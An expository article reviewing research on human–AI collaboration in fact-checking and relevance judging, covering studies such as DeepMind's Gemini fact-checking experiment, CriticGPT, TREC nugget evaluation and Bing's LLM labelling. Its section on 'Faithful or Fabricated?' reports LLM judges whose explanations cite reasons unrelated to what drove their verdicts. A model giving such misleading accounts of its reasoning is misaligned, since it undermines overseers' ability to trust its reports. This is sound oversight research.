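The study used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot, then called Bard, gave users in late 2023 and early 2024. For example, an answer about why lakes turn green might mention phosphorus and nitrogen and add, "These elements act as fertilizers for algae." Three trained fact-checkers had marked each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers treated the majority verdict as correct.

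The people in the experiments were less specialised. The researchers recruited them through Prolific and screened them for general competence but not for skill at checking facts. Participants could search the web themselves.

The AI was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained to check a sentence in five steps. It split the sentence into claims, searched the web, copied relevant quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and took the most common verdict. They used the share of the remaining runs that gave this verdict as the AI's confidence.

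The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for a single person without help. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time. Jain and colleagues focused on these sentences because people had the most to add there.

They divided participants into ten groups of about 72 people. One group worked without help, and the other nine saw different parts of the AI's output:

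- One group saw only the search results.
- One saw the search results and the selected quotations, which the researchers call evidence.
- Six saw various combinations of the verdict, the confidence, and the quotations with the reasoning.
- One saw two full outputs that defended opposite verdicts, as in a one-round debate.

The instructions warned people that the AI could be wrong.

### Better when the AI was right, worse when it was wrong

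The table shows how often single participants were right on the 280 sentences.

| What people saw | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong | All 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45% follows from the other two figures in its row and the AI's accuracy on these sentences.)

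Quotations with search results were the only kind of help that clearly improved overall accuracy (p = 0.023). They helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Reasoning and a verdict helped more when the AI was right, but made people less accurate than chance when it was wrong. These two effects nearly cancelled out, so overall accuracy alone would not have revealed the harm.

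Showing people the AI's verdict with a confidence score clearly lowered their accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong, while showing the verdict alone did not. The two results fell close to the usual significance threshold, on opposite sides, so they don't show that adding the score reduced accuracy further. Still, the verdicts with scores misled people even though the scores on these sentences were never above 62%.

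The debate did not help people, though it did no clear harm. Their accuracy was 64.9%, slightly below that of people without help. Jain and colleagues note that they had not trained the model to argue both sides, and that the debate gave people about twice as much text as the next longest display. People may have ignored the debate.

Paying people for accuracy did not solve the problem. Some participants were offered a bonus worth an hour's pay if they reached 80% accuracy. When they worked without the AI's help, they did better on the sentences it got wrong (67.1%, compared with 61.4% for people offered no bonus). But the AI's reasoning and verdict misled them as much as they misled people offered no bonus.

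The figures in the table also suggest that showing the verdict and reasoning would be the best option only when the AI is right about 74% to 76% of the time, assuming people reacted the same way to other sentences. Below that range, showing quotations alone would work better. Above it, the AI alone would be more accurate than a single person who had seen its full output. Having several people vote might widen the range.

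### Combining the ratings by the AI's confidence

Jain and colleagues then combined the two kinds of rating. They kept the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and used the majority vote of several people for the other 280 sentences. People without help were right on 71.3% of those, and using their votes raised accuracy on the whole set from 87.7% to 89.3%. In a later round, the majority vote of people who saw the quotations was right on 84.5% of the 280, and the combined accuracy was 91.3%.

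Practice probably explains part of the second improvement. The 89.3% came from the first round of the study, and earlier participants could take part again in the round with quotations. When the researchers later tested both versions at the same time with more experienced people, combined accuracy was 90.3% without help and 90.5% with quotations. Combining people and AI still worked, but the quotations no longer added anything noticeable. Showing the AI's full output, including its confidence, now lowered individual participants' accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

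The researchers also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they reported results on, which may make the combined figures look a little too good.

### Other studies of explanations

An earlier study, from 2024, had more encouraging results. Wang and colleagues had a language model label texts and explain each label. A second model, the verifier, picked out labels that were probably wrong, and people labelled those items again. *It's Not Just Labeling* (2025), a later paper on image labelling, reports that this combination of people and explanations significantly improved the labels. But an average improvement doesn't show what happened on the items where the explanation supported a wrong label, and the DeepMind results suggest that those are the items to examine.

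*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations on questions where GPT-5-mini had low confidence. People saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right. It rose by 5.3 points where the model was wrong, which was not statistically significant. In these cases the explanations did no measurable harm, but they did not reliably help people correct the model. People tended to stick with the first answer even when the second was correct.

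In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this by showing people three candidate answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet in random order and hiding the model's confidence. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, the most common answer among three people was correct 36.7% of the time without help and 20.6% with the candidates. In one dataset about detecting lies by AI systems, when the list included the correct answer but Sonnet had ranked another one first, only 11% of the people who chose from the list picked the correct one.

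Shi and colleagues call their comparison observational, so differences between the groups may explain part of the drop. On two of the eight datasets, the Sonnet that assisted people could not search the web, but the Sonnet that the researchers scored could, so the two may sometimes have made different mistakes. Even so, people do not seem to weigh alternatives just because they are offered.

### When checking is cheaper than judging from scratch

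Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, propose a reason why explanations so often disappoint. They argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets a person check the answer, and that checking has to take less effort than working out the answer anew.

Their main example is a maze. An AI claims there is a way through, and a person has to decide whether that is true. Without an explanation, the person must either trust the AI or solve the maze. If the AI draws the path, the person can trace it and see whether it runs through a wall. The person and the AI can then do better together than either would alone, even if the AI is often wrong.

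Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments. In their view, only five had explanations that people could use to check the answer, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. This happened in three of the other 24, and in those three it also happened when people saw only the AI's answer and confidence. The pattern is clear, but Fok and Weld sorted the explanations themselves after the results were known. The tasks also differed, and some predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, can't be checked however good the explanation is.

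Relevance labels show the difference well. Suppose the query is "can I take a bicycle on the night train to Vienna?" and the item is a long page from a railway company. A model labels it relevant and gives one of two explanations:

- A quotation: "Night trains to Vienna carry bicycles in the luggage van. Booking required."
- A reason: "The page offers thorough information on night trains and directly addresses the user's question about bicycles."

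The assessor can search the page for the quotation in the first explanation and read the lines around it. If the quotation is there and answers the query, the label is right. The second explanation would sound just as good if the page never mentioned bicycles, so the assessor can check it only by reading the page, which the model was supposed to make unnecessary.

Suppose that reading the page takes 180 seconds and checking the quotation takes 20. The model's label is right 80% of the time, and the quotation holds up whenever the label is right. The assessor reads the whole page only when the quotation fails, so the average time is:

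20 + 0.2 × 180 = 56 seconds

More generally, suppose checking a label takes time c, judging the item yourself takes time s, and a share p of labels are right. Checking first takes c + (1 − p)s on average, so it saves time when c is less than p × s. That limit is 144 seconds in this example, and it would be 18 seconds if the model were right only a tenth of the time.

Quotations don't help people catch every error. If the model labels the page "not relevant", it has no passage to quote, because no passage can show that the answer is missing from the rest of the page. Fok and Weld point out the same limit for mazes, since a path that hits a wall doesn't prove that there is no other way through. Quotations therefore help people catch a judge that is too generous, as UMBRELA was, more than one that overlooks relevant pages. They also can't settle a question that the page can't answer. A quotation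 from the page about lemon juice would prove that the page recommends it for cancer, but not that the treatment works.

When a question is split into parts that people can check, the parts may not cover the original question. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini break tasks into smaller ones and pass the uncertain ones to people. This improved accuracy on questions about long texts but not on detecting deception. Given a conversation in which an AI system might be deceiving someone about gardening, the model produced subtasks about the gardening advice but none about whether the system was behaving suspiciously.

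The DeepMind experiment only partly fits the theory. Quotations were the most useful kind of help, as the theory predicts. But people who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict had the same kind of quotations, and they still followed the AI when it was wrong. An explanation that people can check helps only if they check it, and accepting a verdict takes less effort than even a quick check. People without a verdict to accept had to judge from the quotations themselves, which is also why quotations did not save time. Every kind of help made people slower than those who had none, and quotations were among the slowest.

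### Reasons that did not produce the verdict

A model can write a convincing reason that had nothing to do with how it reached its verdict. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what led to the verdict. Fok and Weld think faithfulness matters little for a single decision. If the railway page contains the sentence about bicycles, the page is relevant, whatever made the model label it relevant.

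But people also use reasons to decide how far to trust a model judge on items they won't see. Suppose an assessor reads 50 explanations that each give broader coverage as the reason for the choice. The assessor may conclude that the judge rewards coverage and let it judge the remaining items unchecked. If the judge actually rewards length, it will choose answers that are merely padded.

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple tested for this problem in *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026). They asked five small open models, including Llama 3.1 8B, to pick the better of two summaries of a document and explain the choice. In most of the tests, one model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so they differed little in quality. They kept the texts fixed and changed only the labels above them, which named either a language model or an older summarising program as the source. They swapped the labels,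 removed them, or replaced them with a meaningless official-looking badge.

When the judges had seen swapped labels and then saw the corrected ones, they changed their verdict in 76 to 85% of cases, although the summaries were the same. The explanations could change even when the verdict did not. For two of the five models, roughly 25 to 43% of these explanations used wording that matched the label shown, compared with 10% or less for the other three.

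In another test, the researchers padded one of the summaries with repetition. Between 30 and 55% of the explanations then reflected the padding, for example by treating the extra length as detail. Telling the models to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency raised this to between 48 and 70%. The list seems to have given the models better-sounding reasons to cite for a preference that came from the padding.

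Some of the numbers should be read with caution. Tapwal and colleagues report that when the verdict stayed the same, the explanations changed by 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. By their formula, this would mean that the two explanations had largely opposite meanings, which is hard to believe when both defend the same verdict. They also give no confidence intervals. The models have only 7 to 9 billion parameters, so stronger judges may behave better. No one tested whether the explanations misled human readers.

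Their remedy was to make the judge collect evidence before stating a preference. It first wrote notes on each criterion, with quotations, and could not change them afterwards. It then gave scores based only on the notes, and the scores decided the verdict. With this procedure, the judges changed their verdict after seeing the corrected labels in only 5 to 22% of cases. Much of this stability came from ties, which are the right verdict for two paraphrases. The judges declared ties for 82 to 94% of equivalent summaries, while judges with the simple prompt almost never did.

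This procedure would also give a human checker quotations to look up. It doesn't guarantee a fair selection, because a judge could still quote only the passages that favour one side.

### Critiques that point out flaws

An explanation gives reasons why the verdict is right, so a person who reads it learns little about what might be wrong. A model can instead look for mistakes. OpenAI trained such a model, CriticGPT, to help people review computer code (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and kept a record of them. They then rated critiques of the code, and the researchers trained a model from the GPT-4 family to write critiques that people would rate highly.

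CriticGPT attached each comment to a quoted piece of code, so a reviewer knew where to look. One comment was that a check meant to keep users inside a folder would also accept another folder with a similar name. A programmer can test that claim without reviewing the whole program, the kind of shortcut Fok and Weld ask for.

CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than the human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. On bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself, people preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless".

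In the combined version, reviewers started with CriticGPT's comments already on the form. They often left comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often added their own. The resulting critiques were more complete than the ones people wrote alone, and contained fewer invented bugs than the model's. But reviewers working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone, so they helped mainly by removing the bugs it had invented.

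False alarms waste reviewers' time, and reviewers may also believe them. McAleese and colleagues warn that an invented bug could mislead people into a mistake they would otherwise have avoided. How much this matters depends on how many errors there are to find. Suppose a critic examines 10,000 relevance labels and objects to 80% of the wrong ones and 20% of the right ones. An assessor reviews only the labels the critic objected to and decides correctly nine times out of ten.

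| | 1,000 labels wrong at first | 200 labels wrong at first |
|---|---|---|
| Justified objections | 800 | 160 |
| False alarms | 1,800 | 1,960 |
| Wrong labels that the assessor corrects | 720 | 144 |
| Right labels that the assessor spoils | 180 | 196 |
| Labels wrong at the end | 460 | 252 |

In the first case, the critic more than halves the number of errors. In the second, the same assessor reviews more than 2,000 objections from the same critic, and the labels end up worse than they were. Both of OpenAI's test sets consisted of code with known bugs, so they are closer to the first case and provide little evidence about how a critic and an assessor would perform on answers that are mostly correct.

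A team can adjust this balance to some extent. Longer critiques by CriticGPT caught more bugs but also contained more invented ones and more trivial complaints, and CriticGPT has a setting that controls the length. To choose the length well, a team needs to estimate how many labels are wrong, which it can do by judging a random sample from scratch.

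## People write the criteria and the model applies them

A person can decide what a good answer must contain, and a model can then check only which answers contain it. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Dietz, 2026) presents a prototype tool built on this idea. The tool puts into practice what Faggioli and colleagues, including Dietz, had called balanced competence partitioning, in which people and models each do the tasks they are better at.

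Dietz rejects two common ways of involving people. She argues that when people accept or reject a model's verdict, they see it before forming an opinion and tend to rubber-stamp it. When experts score long answers without help, she says, they get tired, miss details and have to reduce everything to one number that is hard to produce and interpret.

The first objection is somewhat overstated. Dietz cites Agudo and colleagues as evidence of blind agreement, but most people in that study's first experiment moved only part of the way towards the AI's wrong assessment or not at all. The second objection applies to overall scores, but experts can also check individual facts unaided. In 2003, TREC assessors wrote lists of facts by hand and ticked them off in each answer.

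### From a highlighted sentence to a ranking

The facts on such lists are called nuggets, like those TREC later used in its RAG track. In Dietz's tool, a nugget can also be something a good answer should avoid, and the nuggets for one query form a nugget bank. Dietz notes in the revised version of the paper that nuggets do not transfer to other queries, so experts need a new bank for each query.

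Her example is a query about the rising demand for avocados, which 59 systems had answered:

1. The expert reads an answer and highlights the statement that Mexico's avocado industry "has attracted criminal groups and law-enforcement issues".
2. The expert adds a note: "rise in criminal activity due to avocado popularity".
3. The expert clicks "Canonicalize", and a model turns the highlighted text and the note into one question, about how rising global demand has contributed to crime and law-enforcement challenges in Mexico.
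4. The expert chooses a category: "must have", "should have" or "avoid". Here it is "should have".
5. The expert clicks "Check Impact". The model finds the nugget in 21 of the 59 answers, quotes the matching text and grades each match from 1 (only touches on the topic) to 5 (covers it fully).
6. The expert shortens the question to "How does demand for avocados contribute to increased criminal activity?" The model now finds it in 25 of 58 answers, and the expert saves it. (Dietz does not explain why the total fell by one.)
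7. Once the bank is complete, the model matches every nugget to every answer, and the expert inspects the resulting ranking of systems.

During that inspection, the expert can change how much each category counts, switch nuggets off, or see how the systems score on a single nugget. Dietz recommends hiding the systems' names and showing their answers in random order, so that the expert doesn't favour content from a preferred system.

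Only people propose the criteria. Dietz defines accountability as the ability to trace every criterion to something a person did, such as highlighting a passage, writing a note or choosing a category.

### Scoring two answers

Suppose the finished bank has five nuggets. As in Dietz's demonstration, a "must have" nugget is worth 5 points and a "should have" nugget is worth 1 point. An "avoid" nugget subtracts 1 point.

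| Nugget | Category | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| How does avocado farming affect local water supplies? | Must have | Yes | No |
| How does demand for avocados contribute to deforestation? | Must have | Yes | Yes |
| How does demand for avocados contribute to increased criminal activity? | Should have | No | Yes |
| What share of the world's avocados comes from Mexico? | Should have | No | Yes |
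| Claims that avocados grow only in Mexico | Avoid | Yes | No |

The most an answer can earn is 5 + 5 + 1 + 1 = 12 points, so the scores are:

A = (5 + 5 − 1) / 12 = 0.75

B = (5 + 1 + 1) / 12 ≈ 0.58

Answer A wins because of the weights, although it covers fewer of the desired nuggets and contains a false claim. If every nugget counted equally, A would score (2 − 1) / 4 = 0.25 and B would score 3 / 4 = 0.75. A reader who disagrees with the weights can see exactly what to change, which would not be possible with a single overall grade for each answer.

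### Automatic nuggets at TREC 2024

Neither version of Dietz's paper reports a user study, so it is unclear whether experts write better nuggets with the tool than without it, or how long they take. *AIANO* (Khattab, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) reports a 15-participant study of a comparable tool for building retrieval datasets. But that tool offers annotators AI suggestions, so the study can't show whether Dietz is right to put the person first.

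The most relevant evidence comes from AutoNuggetizer, a system for scoring the written answers in TREC's 2024 RAG track. *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues, 2024) reports the first results, and *The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Campos and colleagues, 2025) reports the full comparison.

AutoNuggetizer uses GPT-4o for every step. The model reads the passages labelled at least "related" to the query and builds up a list of short nuggets. It labels each nugget "vital" if a good answer must contain it and "okay" otherwise, and the system keeps the top 20. The model then reads each answer and marks each nugget as supported, partially supported or not supported. The main score is the share of vital nuggets that the answer fully supports.

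On 36 topics, NIST's assessors edited the model's draft of 30 nuggets, which took about an hour per topic. On 20 other topics they wrote the nuggets themselves, which took about two and a half hours per topic. In both cases, the assessor who made the list also matched it to the answers, without seeing the model's matches. With 45 runs and about 14 nuggets per topic, the matching required more than 600 decisions per topic, so even a model that only does the matching would save a lot of work.

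When Pradeep and colleagues ranked the 45 runs by their average scores, the fully automatic ranking had a Kendall's tau of 0.887 with the ranking from edited nuggets, but only 0.727 with the ranking from nuggets that assessors wrote themselves. Part of that gap comes from the number of topics, since tau for edited nuggets fell to 0.826 when the researchers used only 20 of those topics. They suggest that anchoring may explain some of the rest, because assessors who start from a model's draft may end up with a similar list. The topics also differed, so anchoring is only a possible explanation.

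Agreement on single topics was much lower. Tau between the fully automatic scores and those from edited nuggets averaged 0.490 per topic, so about one pair of runs in four was in the opposite order. Pradeep and colleagues had reported a run-level tau of 0.783 and a per-topic tau of 0.518 when only 21 topics were ready. With 36 topics, run-level agreement was higher, but per-topic agreement was not.

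When the assessors edited the nuggets and the model only did the matching, the per-topic tau rose from 0.490 to 0.662. At 0.662, about one pair in six is in the opposite order. Tau also rose when assessors had written the nuggets from scratch, the arrangement closest to Dietz's. Run-level agreement remained strong.

This supports leaving the matching to a model, at least for ranking systems, but it does not show that people write better nuggets than models do. In the fully automatic version, the model and the assessors scored the answers with different lists of nuggets. In the matching-only version they shared one list, so agreement had to improve unless the lists hardly mattered, and they clearly do matter for individual topics. Finding out whose list is better would have required at least a second human list for the same topics, to see how much two people differ.

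### What changed when assessors edited a draft

One of the track's queries was about how African rulers contributed to the triangular trade, the exchange of goods and enslaved people between Europe, Africa and the Americas. Pradeep and colleagues printed the model's list of 19 nuggets and the assessor's edited list of 18. All but one of the 18 repeat a nugget from the model's list or come from splitting one. For example, the assessor split the model's nugget about selling "war captives, criminals, and debtors" into three.

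The assessor's importance labels differed much more from the model's. The model labelled 11 of its nuggets vital, but the assessor labelled only 6 vital in the edited list. The model had labelled 3 of those 6 "okay", including one about transporting captives to coastal forts. The drafts assessors received had no importance labels, so the assessor had to decide each nugget's importance independently.

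Pradeep and colleagues take the hour spent on each topic as a sign that assessors were not approving the drafts without scrutiny. The changes to this list support that. But an assessor can edit carefully and still never think of a nugget that the draft left out. We can't tell from this one example whether that happened, because the draft may have been complete. Dietz's tool avoids the problem by not giving the expert a draft.

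The example also shows how much the choice of nuggets can affect a single answer's score. A GPT-4o answer to this query fully supported 4 of the 9 vital nuggets in the fully automatic version, for a score of 0.44. The assessor found only 1 of the 6 vital nuggets on the edited list in the same answer, for a score of 0.17.

### Criteria that change during grading

Dietz's arrangement works best if experts know what they want from an answer. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) found in *Who Validates the Validators?* that people partly work out what they want while grading. The researchers call this criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but those criteria change as they grade.

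The researchers had built EvalGen, a tool for people who develop software with language models. GPT-4 suggests criteria, the user edits them, and GPT-4 writes several possible checks for each criterion, either as code or as a prompt for an LLM judge. Meanwhile, the user gives some outputs a thumbs up or down. EvalGen then keeps the checks that best match the user's grades.

Nine practitioners spent up to 40 minutes using EvalGen to write checks for a model that picked out well-known people and organisations in tweets. Five of them wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants first rejected any output containing something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. Another noticed that the model sometimes copied a hashtag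 and sometimes turned "#Nike" into "Nike", had to rethink what the rule against hashtags meant, and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

Participants who graded first still refined their criteria later and even went back to change earlier grades. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because these depended on the outputs people happened to see. They compare this to teachers revising a marking scheme as they discover what mistakes students make. With nine people and one main task, the study can't show how common this drift is, but the mechanism is plausible for any open-ended task.

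The same paper offers some evidence for letting people choose the criteria. On product descriptions, four checks based on human-chosen criteria caught 73% of the bad outputs, while nine checks from a fully automatic tool caught 49%. Both sets wrongly rejected good outputs equally often. On summaries of medical calls, both approaches caught 33% of the bad outputs, but the human-chosen criteria needed three checks and the automatic tool needed five. The researchers chose the criteria and graded the outputs themselves, which probably favoured their criteria.

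### Does the tool solve criteria drift?

Dietz argues that "Check Impact" prevents criteria drift because experts notice problems with a nugget while writing it, rather than after grading a whole test set. This should help when a criterion turns out not to mean what the expert intended. In the avocado example, the expert saw which answers matched and changed the question before saving it.

It helps less with criteria that the expert hasn't thought of yet, because "Check Impact" searches for an existing nugget and can't reveal a missing one. In the example it quoted the 21 answers that matched, but a new kind of mistake could be in any of the other 38, and the expert would have to read them to find it. Dietz asks experts to confirm that low-ranked systems leave out useful information, but her demonstration rates 30 of the 59 systems as poor, so a thorough check would take a while.

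New systems make the problem harder. *IR System Evaluation using Nugget-based Test Collections* calls a test collection reusable only if it also correctly assesses systems that did not contribute to it. A nugget bank based on this year's answers may lack an "avoid" nugget for a mistake that next year's systems make, or a "should have" nugget for a useful fact that only those systems find.

The tool makes it easier to change the criteria partway through. If an expert who gives overall scores decides halfway through that water use is essential, they have to review all the earlier answers. With nuggets, the expert adds one question and the model applies it to every answer. The team then has to keep track of versions of the question bank, since scores from different versions are not comparable.

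When criteria are easy to change, it is also easier to lower the standard. In Dietz's demonstration, the tool classified four of seven nuggets as "hard", and she suggests that the bank may be too strict. But a nugget that few answers contain may also be the most useful one in the bank, because it shows what the systems are missing. An expert who deletes it has adapted the criteria to the systems. The participants in Shankar and colleagues' study who changed "all" to "most" may have done the same, or they may have realised that their first rule was unreasonable. The study doesn't show which.

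### Where the model still shapes the result

The shortened avocado question no longer mentions Mexico or law enforcement, so an answer about avocado theft in California would match the new question but not the old one. Some of the additional matches may come from the broader criterion rather than from clearer wording. Although the expert made the change, the model's matches prompted it. An answer can also match a question and still be factually wrong. An answer that blamed avocado demand for crimes that never happened would still address how demand contributes to crime, so the expert might need an "avoid" nugget to catch it.

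An expert may contribute none of their own words to a criterion. The note is optional in TREC Auto-Judge's *Nugget Annotator User Guide*, so an expert can highlight a sentence that one model wrote and have another model turn it into a question. The criterion can still be traced to a person, as Dietz requires, but that person has only picked a sentence and a category. The expert does more than accept a finished list but does not write the criterion.

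**Matching.** In the avocado example, if the model missed the statement about water in answer A, A's score would fall from 0.75 to 0.33, below B's. At TREC, such disagreements were common. On the edited lists, Pradeep and colleagues found that assessors marked 35.6% of nuggets as fully supported and GPT-4o only 27.2%. GPT-4o's labels matched about two-thirds of the assessors' "supported" labels. It labeled 18.7% of the nuggets "partially supported", compared with 6.6% for the assessors.

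Pradeep and colleagues conclude that the model is stricter, which is true for the main score because it counts only full support. But GPT-4o was more generous than the assessors on relevance and citations, so a team can't assume that a model errs in the same direction on every task. A different prompt might also change the result.

Neither the assessor nor the model was always right. The answer about African rulers said that they had received guns from Europe. The assessor counted the nugget about firearms as supported, while the model gave a similar nugget only partial support. But the model found support for the claim that the rulers had transported captives to coastal slave forts, and the assessor did not. The answer mentioned the coast but no forts.

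Experts using Dietz's tool look for nuggets in the systems' answers. If none of the 59 answers mentions that avocado farms are drying up village wells, the expert may not think of it either, and then no system loses points for leaving it out. Hiding the systems' names and shuffling their answers doesn't prevent this. The assessors at TREC worked from retrieved web passages, which may contain facts that no system used. An expert could also write some nuggets before opening any answer and, according to the user guide, can highlight text in the query.

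Dietz wants experts to check that the ranking of systems agrees with their informed impression of those systems. This can expose a badly worded nugget. But in her demonstration, raising the "must have" weight from 5 to 100 immediately reordered the systems, so an expert could adjust the weights until the system they expected to win comes first. Committing to the weights before looking at the ranking would prevent that.

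A team could use TREC Auto-Judge to test part of the approach, because it scores judges by Kendall's tau between their rankings of systems and the official ones from four 2025 tracks. The team could enter one nugget bank that experts wrote with Dietz's tool, one that they edited from a model's draft and one that a model wrote alone, and use the same model to match all three to the systems' responses. If the first bank did no better than the third, the experts' work would not have improved the rankings. People who don't know where each bank came from would still need to compare them to see whether the experts had found important nuggets that the model missed.

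## Models treated as crowd workers under human control

In Dietz's tool, one model checks every answer against the experts' criteria, and no expert has time to review all its work. Researchers who hire crowd workers have a similar problem, since they receive thousands of labels from people they don't know. *Who determines what is relevant?* makes this comparison under the heading "LLMs are the new crowdworkers". When crowd workers replaced trained editors, label quality fell and the number of labels rose enormously. Researchers then developed ways to get reliable labels from workers of uneven quality, and most of these methods also work on models.

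| Control | With crowd workers | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions | Mix in items with known answers | Compare the model's labels with trusted ones |
| Selection | Admit workers who pass a test and remove those who do badly | Choose among models and prompts |
| Repeated labelling | Several people label each item | Several models, prompts or runs label each item |
| Aggregation | Combine the labels by a vote or by weighting | The same |

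The models now judge the items, but the person in charge controls the labels by deciding which models to use, what counts as a right answer on the test questions, and how to combine the results.

### GPT-4 in a managed crowd

He, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4*, managed a crowd with these controls and then added GPT-4 to it. Earlier studies had concluded that GPT-4 labels better than crowd workers, but most had not removed bad workers during labeling, and many had evaluated workers individually instead of combining their labels.

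The task was to sort 3,177 sentence segments from 200 biomedical abstracts into background, purpose, method, finding or other. Twenty people labelled each segment in each of two interfaces, a basic one and an advanced one with colour coding and a time lock to discourage hasty answers. A biomedical expert supplied the reference labels.

Workers first had to watch a tutorial, read the instructions and label an abstract. The researchers then released the real abstracts in four batches of 50. After each batch, the first author labelled 10 abstracts to serve as test questions. The researchers calculated how accurate each worker was on these, how often the worker agreed with the majority, and how often the worker chose the rare label "other". They inspected the work of the 30 most suspicious workers on each measure and barred those who were careless or seemed to be spamming.

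They also tried eight ways of combining the labels. A majority vote counts everyone equally. The Dawid–Skene method, from 1979, estimates each worker's typical mistakes by comparing their labels with everyone else's. It then recalculates the labels, giving reliable workers more weight, and repeats both steps. A simpler "one-coin" version gives each worker a single accuracy figure. The table shows results from the advanced interface.

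| Labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Majority vote, all workers | 44.2% |
| Majority vote, without barred workers | 49.0% |
| One-coin method, all workers | 51.7% |
| One-coin method, without barred workers | 81.5% |
| GPT-4 alone | 83.6% |
| Best combination of GPT-4 and the crowd | 87.5% |

Selection and aggregation each helped only a little, but together they nearly doubled the crowd's accuracy. They didn't have this effect with the basic interface, where the best result was 67.5%, so managing the crowd well doesn't guarantee accurate labels.

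GPT-4 and the crowd did better together because they had different strengths. The crowd was better at recognising findings, while GPT-4 missed about a fifth of them but was better at everything else. Only two of the 16 combinations of interface and aggregation method beat GPT-4 alone, and the researchers could identify them because they had an expert's label for every segment. A team without those labels might easily have chosen another combination and ended up with worse labels than GPT-4's.

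The crowd was also more expensive, at about $8.50 per abstract for 20 workers compared with 61 cents for ten runs of GPT-4. A team might need fewer than 20 workers, though, because even a handful could improve on GPT-4, and adding more to the combination generally lowered accuracy.

### How Bing selects and monitors its model

Bing's labelling system is the best-documented case of managing a model this way, and it relies heavily on test questions. Thomas, Spielman and colleagues (2023) explain in *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* that people who label other people's searches can misunderstand what the searcher wanted. For example, if someone types a bank's name to reach its website, an assessor who doesn't realise this may give a news article about the bank the same grade as the website. Hiring more assessors won't help if they all make the same mistake.

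Bing therefore collects its trusted labels from the searchers themselves. Employees and contractors tag results as good, neutral or bad during their normal searches, at or close to the time they need the information, with the full results page in view. Members of the public also send feedback, and Microsoft staff may review the tags. The team tests a labeller, human or model, by taking two results that a searcher tagged differently and checking whether the labeller scores the searcher's preferred result higher. At the time of the study, the team had about 2.5 million such pairs in about ten languages.

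Because the searchers set the standard, a model can score higher than the assessors, and GPT-4 did:

| Labeller | Accuracy relative to the typical crowd | Labels in the same time | Cost per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical crowd workers | – | 1 | 1 |
| Best crowd workers, with training and close oversight | +19% | 1/15 | 5 |
| Microsoft employees | +24% | 1/100 | 8 |
| GPT-4 | +28% | 10 | 1/20 |

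By these figures, a GPT-4 label cost a hundredth as much as one from the best crowd workers. Thomas and colleagues also report that retraining parts of Bing's ranking system on the model's labels improved relevance by about as much as six months of ordinary progress.

These are Microsoft's own numbers, and nobody outside the company can check them. They don't include the typical crowd's accuracy, so we can't tell how often GPT-4 was right. GPT-4's figure also comes from the best prompt the team had found in private experiments.

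### Testing prompts like job applicants

The team did publish a comparison of prompts on a public test collection, TREC-Robust 2004. The comparison used 3,000 query–document pairs, split equally between highly relevant, relevant and not relevant. The prompt had five optional parts, and switching each one on or off gave 32 versions. Their agreement with the TREC assessors, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.20 to 0.64.

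| Added to the prompt | Average change in kappa |
|---|---|
| A request to score topical match and trustworthiness before giving the overall grade | +0.21 |
| A note on which documents should count as relevant | +0.06 |
| A longer description of the query | +0.01 |
| "You are a search quality rater" | −0.04 |
| A request to simulate five raters | −0.13 |

Researchers took the prompt with the best kappa, a measure of agreement, and rewrote its instructions in 42 ways without changing their meaning. Kappa ranged from 0.50 to 0.72 across the rewrites, and the researchers could not tell which wordings would do better or why. For comparison, the two groups of human judges in the 1998 experiment by Cormack and colleagues had a kappa of 0.52. A small change of wording can therefore make a model look like an average assessor or a very good one, so a team has to test each prompt much as it would test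 each worker.

The best of the 42 prompts may have scored highest only by chance on the documents tested. To check, Thomas and colleagues randomly split the 3,000 pairs in half 1,000 times, each time picking the best rewording on one half and trying it on the other. It beat the original prompt in 989 of the 1,000 trials, so choosing prompts this way seems fairly safe, at least for similar documents.

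The same method can be stricter than human assessors on some material and more generous on other material. On TREC-Robust, the model marked 44% of the documents as not relevant, compared with 33% for the assessors. UMBRELA, which copies Microsoft's method, was more generous than the assessors at TREC in 2024.

### What people still do at Bing

Bing keeps checking the model after choosing it. Every week, trained assessors relabel a sample of the results it labelled recently, chosen to cover different kinds of result. The team watches for changes in how often and in what way the assessors and the model disagree. Large changes are rare, and when the team investigates one, the model is right as often as the assessors. The system also keeps relabelling a fixed set of queries. These labels shouldn't change from day to day, so a change suggests a fault in the labelling system.

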